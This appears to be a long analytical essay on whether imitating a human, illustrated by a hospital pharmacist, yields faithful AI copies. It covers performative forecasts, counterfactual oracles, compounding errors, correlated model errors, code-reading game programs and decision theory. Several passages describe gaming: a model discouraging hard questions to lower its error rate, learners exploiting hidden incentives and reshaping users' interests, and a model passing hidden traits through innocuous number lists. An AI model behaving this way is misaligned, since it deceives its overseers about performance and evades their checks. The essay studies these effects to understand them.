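The only accurate forecast gets the worst score. Publishing either 0 or 1 gets the best score, and the two score equally even though one leads to a shortage in 20% of months and the other in 80%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives another example, in which methods for finding stable points converge to the point with the highest performative risk.

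*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve this. A *strictly proper* scoring rule, such as squared error, gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports what she believes, provided her report doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every such rule, there are some cases where the forecast affects the outcome and only one forecast is self-confirming, but another scores better. For a yes-or-no event, a special rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as we like, but it has to penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. In simulations with five outcomes and squared-error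 scoring, the best-scoring forecasts were on average 0.1 away from the true probabilities.

An advantage of an imitation loss here is that it compares the model with the notebook, so the model can't improve its score by causing or preventing a shortage. Monthly retraining on outcomes doesn't necessarily remove this advantage, because each update treats the latest outcome as fixed while it adjusts the forecast. But the result can then depend heavily on the starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming. With their formula, retraining from 0.59 leads to 0.1, while retraining from 0.61 leads to 0.9. An imitation error of 0.02 could therefore change whether the bank is likely to survive.

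Checking forecasts against outcomes wouldn't reveal this, because the forecasts are accurate at both end points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictors can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Hiding the answer from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a remedy for an AI that can only answer questions, which they call an oracle. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

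1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. With a small probability, software hides the answer from everyone. This is an *erasure*. An automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and people read its answer afterwards.

Let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and let S(F, o) be the score for answering o when the true value is F. The reward is I × S(F, o), so the oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If S is a proper scoring rule, the oracle's best answer is the value of F it would expect if nobody read that answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to explain that the actual state of the world doesn't influence the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. This argument assumes that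 the automatic system can't be manipulated.

In the antibiotic example, the counterfactual oracle answers 0.2, like the imitator trained on the notebook. When the wards read this, the probability still rises to 0.32. The remedy removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but the answer still affects them and can still be inaccurate once they have read it.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a prediction of 6 produced a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but not when people did.

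The oracle also learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the hospital needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and it has to manage without advice in those 1,000 cases. The hospital can't ask a second oracle in those cases, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Asking whether a treatment will work is also useful only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer is hidden, so that the answer can be scored.

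The private answer may still be the right one when we want a warning of what will happen if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a prediction of a future risk should ideally defeat itself. It also describes a version of the oracle whose answers are erased only in the world model it uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers, but the oracle then depends on how well that model represents a world without the oracle's advice.

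### When the world responds to who is answering

Now suppose the pharmacist does publish her forecasts, and the hospital trains a model on those instead. She allows for the wards' reaction, publishes 0.5 and is right. The model also publishes 0.5, but the wards trust it only half as much, so the probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.3p, which is 0.35 when p is 0.5. To be right, the model would have to publish about 0.286. The pharmacist's forecast was partly a claim about her own influence on the wards, and the model's influence is weaker, so the same forecast is wrong when the model publishes it.

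The same thing happens with simpler questions. If a nurse asks "Will the ward follow your advice?" or "Can I phone you tonight?", the pharmacist's true answer may be false when the imitator gives it, but query equivalence still requires the imitator to give it.

People may also choose their questions to suit the system. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues includes *strategic classification*, in which people change their details to get a better decision. For example, a patient who wants a strong painkiller might be embarrassed to tell a pharmacist three different stories, but not mind telling them to a machine. If the pharmacist and the machine would both refuse the first two stories and accept the third, they are query-equivalent, but the patient would get the painkiller only from the machine.

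### Small errors over many steps

Real imitators match their targets only approximately, and most tests measure the error in situations that the target encountered. The imitator's mistakes can lead it into different situations.

Suppose a model sets a patient's daily dose for 100 days. While the patient's blood level stays where the pharmacist would have kept it, the model chooses a wrong dose with probability 0.001 each day. A wrong dose pushes the level outside the range in her records, and in the worst case all later doses are wrong too. From a test on her records, we would expect 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 wrong doses per patient, but in that worst case the expected number is about 4.9. Doubling the treatment to 200 days nearly quadruples that number, to about 18.8.

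Ross and Bagnell proved the general result in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it: an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations its target encounters can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. This is because the probability that it ever leaves the target's path is at most Tε, and it can then make at most T mistakes. For the 100-day treatment, the limit is 10 wrong doses. The example stays below this because its mistakes are spread evenly over the treatment. If the model had a 0.1 probability of giving its first wrong dose on day one and was otherwise perfect on the pharmacist's records, its average error rate would still be 0.001, but the expected number of wrong doses would be 10.

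Ross and colleagues reduce this growth with an interactive training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert at work and train a model to imitate her.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the earlier data and train a new model on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the model that does best on validation.

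The model now learns what the pharmacist would do after one of its own mistakes. Let u be the most extra harm that one wrong action can cause if the pharmacist takes over immediately after it. The extra harm over T steps is then at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that arise during training. If the pharmacist could always limit the harm from a wrong dose to the equivalent of three bad days, uTε for the 100-day treatment would be 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If a single wrong dose could do permanent harm, u could be as large as T, and the guarantee would be no better than before.

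Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, where mistakes do little harm. A hospital would need to run step 2 on simulated patients, or have the pharmacist check each dose before anyone gave it.

Later research has made the original result look less discouraging for text. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) confirms that T²ε is the best possible limit if we know only the error rate per step, but shows that training with the logarithmic loss, the imitation loss from the first section, can do better than that limit. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task if one of the available models matches the expert exactly, the same parameters control every step, and the total reward stays within a fixed range. When rewards can add up at every step, the number grows only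 in proportion to the length for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, but it can still grow with the square of the length for an expert who chooses partly at random.

Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even if the physical system is stable on its own, because it can become unstable when an imperfect imitator controls it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when actions are discrete, as they are for a model choosing words.

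This is still a problem in distilling language models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same worst-case growth in error, with the square of the length, for a student model that trains only on text its teacher has written. The DAgger-like alternative is to let the student write and have the teacher assess each token. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that when students were trained this way on multi-turn tasks, the teacher assigned steadily lower probability to their text as a task went on, and longer training didn't help.

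The teacher's guidance can also become less reliable when it has to continue from text it wouldn't have written, as *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) notes. Similarly, the pharmacist's judgement is trustworthy partly because she doesn't get patients into strange situations, so her advice about the ones an imitator creates may be worse than usual.

### Making the questions easier

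An imitator that affects its own future queries could also improve its score by making them easier. Suppose 40% of the hospital's questions are hard, and the model gets 10% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 4.6%. If its long-winded replies discourage nurses from asking three quarters of the hard questions, the rate falls to about 2.3%, although the model is no better at answering any of them.

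Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems would take advantage of such an effect. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist. In one of their tests, a learner played repeatedly against its own previous move and received these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
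|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximise only its reward in the current round, so it should have defected every time, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it did. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this addition, large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still training only for immediate reward, but the selection step favoured learners whose earlier moves had improved their current situation.

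Q-learning, a different algorithm that didn't use a population, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, so selection wasn't the only cause. It sometimes explored at random but mostly repeated its previous move, so it tended to see the rewards for cooperating just after it had cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and affected which readers came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not on the news site. The systems were very small and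 their environments were built to contain the incentive, so the results show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

Later work on performative prediction treats the same kind of shift differently. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data they bring about. The best such model may be using the incentive that Krueger and colleagues wanted to hide.

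Only an approximate imitator can make its questions easier in this way, because an exact one always gives the target's answers. Training on a stored set of questions doesn't reward it for doing so. But if the hospital runs 20 versions of the model and each month keeps the one that agreed most often with the pharmacist on the questions it received, the hospital may select a version that discourages nurses from asking hard questions.

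### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

An embedded imitator can also affect the answers it has to predict. Suppose the pharmacist now reads the model's answer before giving her own, and the hospital retrains the model on her answers. On one question she would answer yes half the time if she worked alone, but the model answers yes 90% of the time. If she accepts the model's answer in 95% of cases and otherwise decides for herself, she answers yes in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 88% of cases. The two appear to agree closely, but each round of retraining removes only a twentieth of the gap between the model's rate and the 50% she would give alone.

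Imitative amplification has this structure by design, because M learns to imitate Amp(M), a human who consults M. Its fixed point, M = Amp(M), resembles the self-confirming forecast p = f(p) and, like it, might not be unique. If the human passed every question to M unchanged and repeated the reply, any model would be a fixed point, and zero loss would not be evidence that its answers were good. The method therefore depends on the humans doing some of the work of answering.

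Researchers have studied the general problem using AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program could approximate from below, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of these environments, so they don't include a world that contains another AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains.

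Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct repair, a version called *joint AIXI* that predicts its actions and observations together, as one sequence that the same rules might explain.

Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's method of prediction can fail in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and then observes the same digit. For some sequences of choices, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will match the choice. No program could generate these worst-case sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

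The predictor allows for the sequence coming to an end, so its probabilities can add up to less than one, and the failure depends on this. If we rescale them to add up to one, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment in the class. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer another version, *reflective AIXI*, which considers a larger class of environments, including ones as hard to compute as the agent itself. This removes the mismatch, but the agent still has unlimited computing power. These results show that more computing power alone doesn't solve the problem of predicting a world that contains the predictor, but the director can't learn from them how a real imitator will behave.

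### When the world changes the imitator

AIXI also assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. A real imitator consists of files that people update and software that selects its inputs. Suppose each monthly update introduced errors on a random 1% of the questions the model had been getting right. After a year, a model that once matched the pharmacist on every question would match her on about 89% of them, and the director's original test results would not show the decline.

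The software around a model can change how the model behaves even if the model's files stay the same. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls this *wrapper sensitivity*. The software controls how prompts are phrased, what is stored in memory, and when the system stops or tries again, and a small change to any of these can make a reliable system unstable. Training a model on the consequences of its own actions can help, according to the paper, but many of these decisions are still made outside the model.

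For example, suppose the pharmacist and the model would each respond to a certain prescription with a dose 10% of the time and ask for a kidney test the other 90%. The hospital's software accepts only a dose, so it discards any other reply and resubmits the prescription, making up to five attempts. The probability that the model gives a dose at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The pharmacist would remember that she had already asked for a test, but the model has no record of earlier attempts. The model matches the pharmacist's probabilities on every attempt, yet the patient is about four times as likely to get the drug without a kidney test.

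## What changes when many copies run or meet?

So far, a single imitator has replaced a single pharmacist. But the hospital can run hundreds of copies of its model, ask several the same question, and let them interact. Query equivalence determines how likely any one copy is to give each answer, but not how the answers of different copies vary together.

### Eleven votes or one

Suppose the hospital puts a difficult question to eleven pharmacists and follows the majority. Each of them has a momentary lapse with probability 0.05 and then answers wrongly, and the lapses are independent. The majority is wrong if at least six of them are wrong. If C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k pharmacists out of eleven, this has probability

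Σ C(11, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(11−k) ≈ 0.0000058,

where the sum runs from k = 6 to k = 11. That is about six in a million.

The hospital now replaces the pharmacists with eleven copies of a model that gives the wrong answer to this question with probability 0.05. To save money, the supplier stores the first copy's answer and returns it for the other ten. The eleven answers are therefore all right or all wrong, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time, more than 8,000 times as often as before. Yet each answer, taken alone, is wrong with probability 0.05, just like a pharmacist's. The same would happen if all the copies used the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

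The trouble here doesn't come from using copies as such. If each copy made its own random choices, the eleven answers would be independent and the vote would be as reliable as the pharmacists' vote. What fails is the assumption that the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities:

M(a₁, …, a₁₁ | x) = M(a₁ | x) × … × M(a₁₁ | x).

This holds only if the answers are independent once we know the question. The stored answer affects ten of the copies without appearing in any query, so it violates the earlier induction result's premise that the world affects a system only through the messages it receives. If we instead treated each group as one system whose answer is a list of eleven answers, the two groups would fail the test of query equivalence, as they should.

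Real pharmacists aren't fully independent either. If all eleven learned from a textbook with a misprint, they might all make the same mistake, and a set of copies that erred independently would do better than the pharmacists. The copies would still not be faithful, because a faithful group has to match how its targets' errors are correlated.

### Many calls inside one answer

This matters more for HCH than for a vote, because people in HCH rely on many other answers. Suppose a tree has twenty levels, and people at the bottom work alone and make mistakes with probability 0.01. Each person above them gives the same subquestion to three copies of herself and takes the majority answer. If that answer is correct, she spoils it with probability 0.01.

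If the slips are independent, the three subanswers rarely go wrong together, and the error rate at the top is only about 1.03%. If everyone on a level slips at the same time, asking three copies is no better than asking one. The answer at the top is then right only if there are no slips on any of the 20 levels, so the error rate is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The definition of HCH leaves open which of these is correct, because it specifies that the machine answers as the human would but not whether two calls with the same question involve separate lapses. If every call starts the same simulated person in exactly the same state, she makes the same mistake every time, and the 18% belongs to the target as well as to the imitator. Anyone who wants a faithful copy of HCH has to decide this first, and can't do so with an imitation loss that scores one answer at a time.

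Iterated Amplification can also make the effect of shared errors visible in single answers. Suppose the model X is wrong on a subquestion with probability 0.05, and the human asks three copies and follows the majority. If the copies' errors are independent, the group is wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If the errors are shared, it is wrong 5% of the time. In the next round, X learns to give the group's answers, so the difference between shared and independent errors appears in X's single answers, where it didn't before. But the group's answers are now the training target, so if the errors are shared, X gets a perfect loss by learning to be wrong 5% of the time.

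### Do different models make different mistakes?

Recent measurements suggest that asking models from several companies would protect the hospital from shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has four options and both models pick a wrong one at random, they agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

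*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured what this does to a vote. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If each of the 15 had been right 80% of the time, independently on every question, the majority would have been right about 99.6% of the time. (The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models can outvote a stronger one and the hospital may not know in advance which is best.)

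Some of this agreement must come from the questions. People choose tempting wrong options too, and neither result compares the models with a group of humans. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to allow for this. It takes five answers from each of two models and compares all 25 pairs. The score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer, divided by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose one model chooses the same wrong option all five times, while the other chooses that option three times, a different wrong option once and the right one once. Then 15 of the 25 pairs share a wrong answer, and the score is 0.6. The baseline uses how often wrong answers from other models coincide on the same question. Two models that score well above it probably have something in common besides a tempting option.

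The measurements show that it is a poor default to assume models make errors independently, even when they have different names and makers. They don't show a failure of query equivalence, because none of these models exactly imitates another. The director would need to look at which questions each model gets wrong, since two models with the same overall error rate could make their mistakes on the same questions or on entirely different ones.

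### Opponents who can read the code

Copies can also affect each other through their internal workings, if other programs can inspect them. Suppose two hospitals each use a program to decide whether to share a scarce drug. If both share, each gains 2 points. If both refuse, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. Each hospital earns an extra point by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both share than if both refuse. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, where sharing counts as cooperating and refusing as defecting.

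The outcome can change if each program reads the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of such programs in which neither side can gain by submitting a different program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the simplest example CliqueBot. It cooperates if its opponent's code matches its own character for character, and otherwise defects. If both hospitals submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the hospital that switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

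This cooperation is easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that such a program will defect against a version of itself with an added comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores.

We can use this to build two programs that give the same answers but get different outcomes. Let A be CliqueBot, and let B be A with a comment added. Suppose B still compares its opponent's code with the text of A, not with its own. Each program's query is its opponent's code. Both cooperate if that code is the text of A and defect otherwise, so they give the same answer to every query.

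| Match | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A against A | Each reads A's text and cooperates | 2 and 2 |
| A against B | A reads B's text and defects; B reads A's text and cooperates | 3 for A, 0 for B |
| B against B | Each reads B's text and defects | 1 and 1 |

B is a perfect imitator of A by the standard of query equivalence, but A exploits it. The induction result doesn't apply because a program now influences the world through its code as well as its answers, since its code is part of its opponent's query. Similarly, ordinary software that checks a program's digital signature before accepting it will reject the program if a single character has changed.

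### Opponents who want a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that would cooperate without requiring an opponent's code to be identical to their own. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. (Arithmetic can express this because a program's code can be written as a number.) FairBot looks for a proof rather than simulating its opponent because two programs that simulated each other would run forever. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

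When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent. Which one happens depends on *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
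2. The axioms can prove step 1, because it follows directly from FairBot's code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can therefore prove P.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this argument to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. If a hospital switched to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot would find no proof of cooperation, so both would defect and the hospital would get 1 instead of 2. The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, where CliqueBot would defect.

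FairBot is a *modal agent*, Barasz and colleagues' term for an agent that chooses only according to what it can prove about how its opponents behave. They prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if it is provable from the axioms that the two make the same choice against everyone. Modal agents therefore treat an imitator the same as the system it imitates if the two provably make the same choices, however different their code.

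Two programs that make the same choices can still get different results if an opponent responds to their text. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same test, so the two programs make the same choice against every opponent. Now suppose a third program cooperates only if its opponent's text is exactly FairBot's. It and FairBot cooperate with each other, and both get 2. JustBot also cooperates with the third program, because that program provably cooperates with FairBot, but the third program defects because JustBot's text is different, so JustBot gets 0.

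A version of FairBot that could really run would also have to limit the length of the proofs it searches. Suppose the limit is 10,000 lines. If the shortest proof that one program cooperates has 1,000 lines, and the shortest for an equivalent but obscurely written program has 1,000,000, this FairBot cooperates with the first and defects against the second. A distilled neural network is more like the second program, because it is hard to prove anything about what it will do. Opponents that require a proof might therefore defect against it even if it matches a simple program on every query.

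Barasz and colleagues don't claim that their results describe real negotiations. They mention that the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability and might need impossibly long computations. But the examples are enough to show that two systems that answer every query the same way aren't guaranteed the same treatment from an opponent that can read their code.

### Choosing for every copy at once

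A program might also take its copies into account without reading their code. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same code and the same experiences, and ask whether one should act as if it controlled both. They say the answer depends on where we draw the boundary around "yourself".

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, think an agent should take into account that anyone who reasons as she does will make the same choice. In their main example, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

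An agent who follows *causal decision theory* compares what her possible actions would cause. Her choice can't affect what happens in the other room, and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. An agent who follows *functional decision theory* asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. Her twin uses the same procedure, so either both cooperate or both defect. She cooperates and leaves with $1,000,000.

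Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, we can be confident that the other will too, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, likewise say that implementations of the same function agree for logical rather than causal reasons.

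A pharmacist has no copies of herself, so imitating her doesn't prepare a model for problems that arise when many copies make the same decision. Suppose 900 clinics each ask their own copy of the model whether to order an antiviral drug for a patient who would benefit slightly, and the regional store has 300 courses. Asked about one clinic, the pharmacist would say yes, because one course barely reduces the supply. All 900 copies therefore say yes, and the store is empty before the seriously ill patients arrive. A copy that followed functional decision theory would choose its answer based on what would happen if every copy gave it, and might tell the clinic to wait, but that would no longer be the pharmacist's answer. An exact imitator would give it only if the clinics mentioned the other copies in the query and the pharmacist would change her own answer on hearing about them.

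Computing the same function also doesn't guarantee that two programs will make the same choice. A and B in the table compute the same function, but when they meet, each receives the other's text as input. Because those texts differ, one defects and the other cooperates. The twins can be relied on to choose alike only because their situations match as well.

### Is there a fact about which function a machine computes?

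MacAskill (2019) objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no objective fact settles whether two machines are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it answers 2 + 2 with −4. If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, which makes its algorithm different from ours. If people there use "−" for positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and what they compute depends on how we choose to read their outputs. If so, functional decision theory's advice depends on an arbitrary choice.

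Demski, in his reply to MacAskill, accepts that this is a serious challenge but says he needs such a fact anyway. Anyone who thinks an organism suffers because of the computation in its brain must also believe there is a fact about which computation that is. This argument won't persuade people who reject that view of suffering, but it means the problem isn't unique to functional decision theory.

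Another commenter replied that we can choose the interpretation that matters for the problem. An agent and a simulation of her differ in weight, power consumption and speed. These differences matter if the payoffs depend on them, but we can ignore them if the payoffs depend only on whether each cooperates. In that case, it also makes no difference if one writes "cooperate" in English and the other writes it in French.

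A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a recent blog post that repeats MacAskill's objection, gives a more detailed version. Suppose one twin runs in the programming language C, and the other runs in the same language with capital and small letters swapped. The first twin can prove that translating a program between the languages never changes what it does. So if it cooperates, it can work out that its twin does too, without deciding whether the two are "really" the same algorithm.

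These replies seem good enough for cases with an exact translation. They help less with a distilled imitator, which has no line-by-line translation into its target. The blog post argues that equal outputs can't be the whole test, because functional decision theory is supposed to treat some perfect correlations as mere coincidence. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares allow calculators of different designs to count as computing the same function. So it is unclear whether the pharmacist should regard her own imitator as a twin, even if it would answer every question as she would.

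Using the theory also requires working out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, which is like working out what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper, wondered why they didn't suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this situation". If the director only wants to predict her copies, she can avoid the dispute by running two of them on the same input and counting how often they agree. But if the copies reason about each other, their behavior may depend on which theory they have picked up.

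### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues) shows how an agent could come to cooperate with its copies by prediction alone. Like joint AIXI, its agents predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They can therefore use what they learn about themselves to learn about others, for example when AI systems share a base model or have separately arrived at similar strategies.

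These agents follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. In the drug-sharing game, suppose an agent thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability q. If it cooperates, it expects 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q points. If it defects, it expects q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better news if q is above 0.75. An exact copy (q = 1) meets this condition, and so does a merely similar agent with q = 0.8. The calculation doesn't require reading any code or deciding which function a machine computes.

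This approach has a well-known problem. Suppose a lesion in the body makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion, so someone who follows evidential decision theory would abstain, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares designed their theory partly to avoid this result. A copy that follows evidential decision theory might similarly make the mistake of giving up something useful because of a correlation that its choice can't affect.

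Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a stable pattern of behaviour, in which each responds as well as it can given its beliefs about itself and the others. The proof requires that the true world, including the agent, is among the possibilities the agent considers. Their ideal agent meets this condition using a mathematical device that no real computer could run. They also show that preferring simple explanations leads this agent to expect some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because a world containing similar agents takes less information to describe. The paper points out that language models predict both their own words and the words of others, but the proofs don't show that copies of today's models would cooperate.

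### What copies pass on to each other

Copies can also influence each other through text that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the plain lists and trained a second model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The same method could pass on a tendency to give harmful answers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models.

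A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let θ be the parameters that both models start with, and suppose that the teacher's special training changed them by a small amount d. The student still has parameters θ, and it now learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let J be the matrix that says how the outputs on those inputs change when the parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately Jd. A small training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

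s = ηJᵀJd.

The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is s · d = η|Jd|², which is never negative. So the student's step never points against the teacher's, and usually points partly in the same direction, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher, the same change may have a quite different effect, and the calculation no longer applies.

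Everything the student learns comes from the teacher's outputs, so this isn't a way around the query boundary. If an imitator gave every answer with exactly the pharmacist's probabilities, a student would learn the same from it as from her. The trait is passed on through small differences between the teacher's number lists and those an ordinary model would write. If the director checks only that the answers are medically correct, she may miss such differences and approve a model whose remaining errors look like noise to her but have a consistent effect on the next model the hospital trains from the same starting weights.

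Copies may also write to each other directly, for example through a shared file. Each message is an output of the copy that writes it and an input to any copy that reads it, so full query equivalence would cover it. But the pharmacist has never received a message from a copy of herself, so her records can't show how she would reply, and a test drawn from them won't include such a message.

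## Can the comparison be widened until it certifies a faithful copy?

Since matching answers leave out so much, the director could count other outputs too, such as the time the model takes and the heat it gives off. She could shield the model so that effects she hasn't counted can't get out, or inspect what happens inside it. Or she could stop requiring sameness and instead limit the model's time, energy and side effects. All of these would help, but each has a drawback, and counting more outputs is immediately a problem if the target is HCH.

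### A target with no hardware

Write d for the *physical profile* of an answer: the running time, the energy used and any changes to the host computer. The wider comparison requires

M(a, d | x) = T(a, d | x) for every query x, answer a and profile d.

Hubinger's proposal to count all possible channels amounts to something like this. But HCH has no hardware, so it has no running time or heat to match, and the right-hand side doesn't exist when T is HCH.

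Someone could specify a profile for HCH, but nothing in the definition of HCH would make that profile the right one. The earlier five-level tree took either 56 years or six hours, depending on how many people worked at once, but its answers were the same. If a computer simulated the people, the time would depend on the computer. HCH proper has no bottom level, so if everyone in it waited for at least one subanswer, it would never finish.

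The pharmacist takes four minutes to answer, gives off about 100 watts of heat and needs food. If the comparison includes everything physical, only a physical duplicate of her can pass. Even she might not match herself an hour later. Comparing probabilities instead of single readings would allow for some of that variation, but it would also require the imitator to be slow and tired exactly as often as she is, which is undesirable.

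The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad faced the same choice of where to compare when he asked what a machine must do to count as having a mind. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2000), he ranks versions of the Turing test by how much must match:

| Level | What must match | A machine pharmacist at this level |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | Some fragment of human ability | Checks pairs of drugs for interactions |
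| T2 | Everything a person can do in words | Answers any typed question as a person could |
| T3 | Everything a person can do with a body as well | Also counts tablets and finds the ward |
| T4 | Internal structure and workings too | Has something that works like a brain inside |
| T5 | Every physical property | Is the same as a person down to the molecules |

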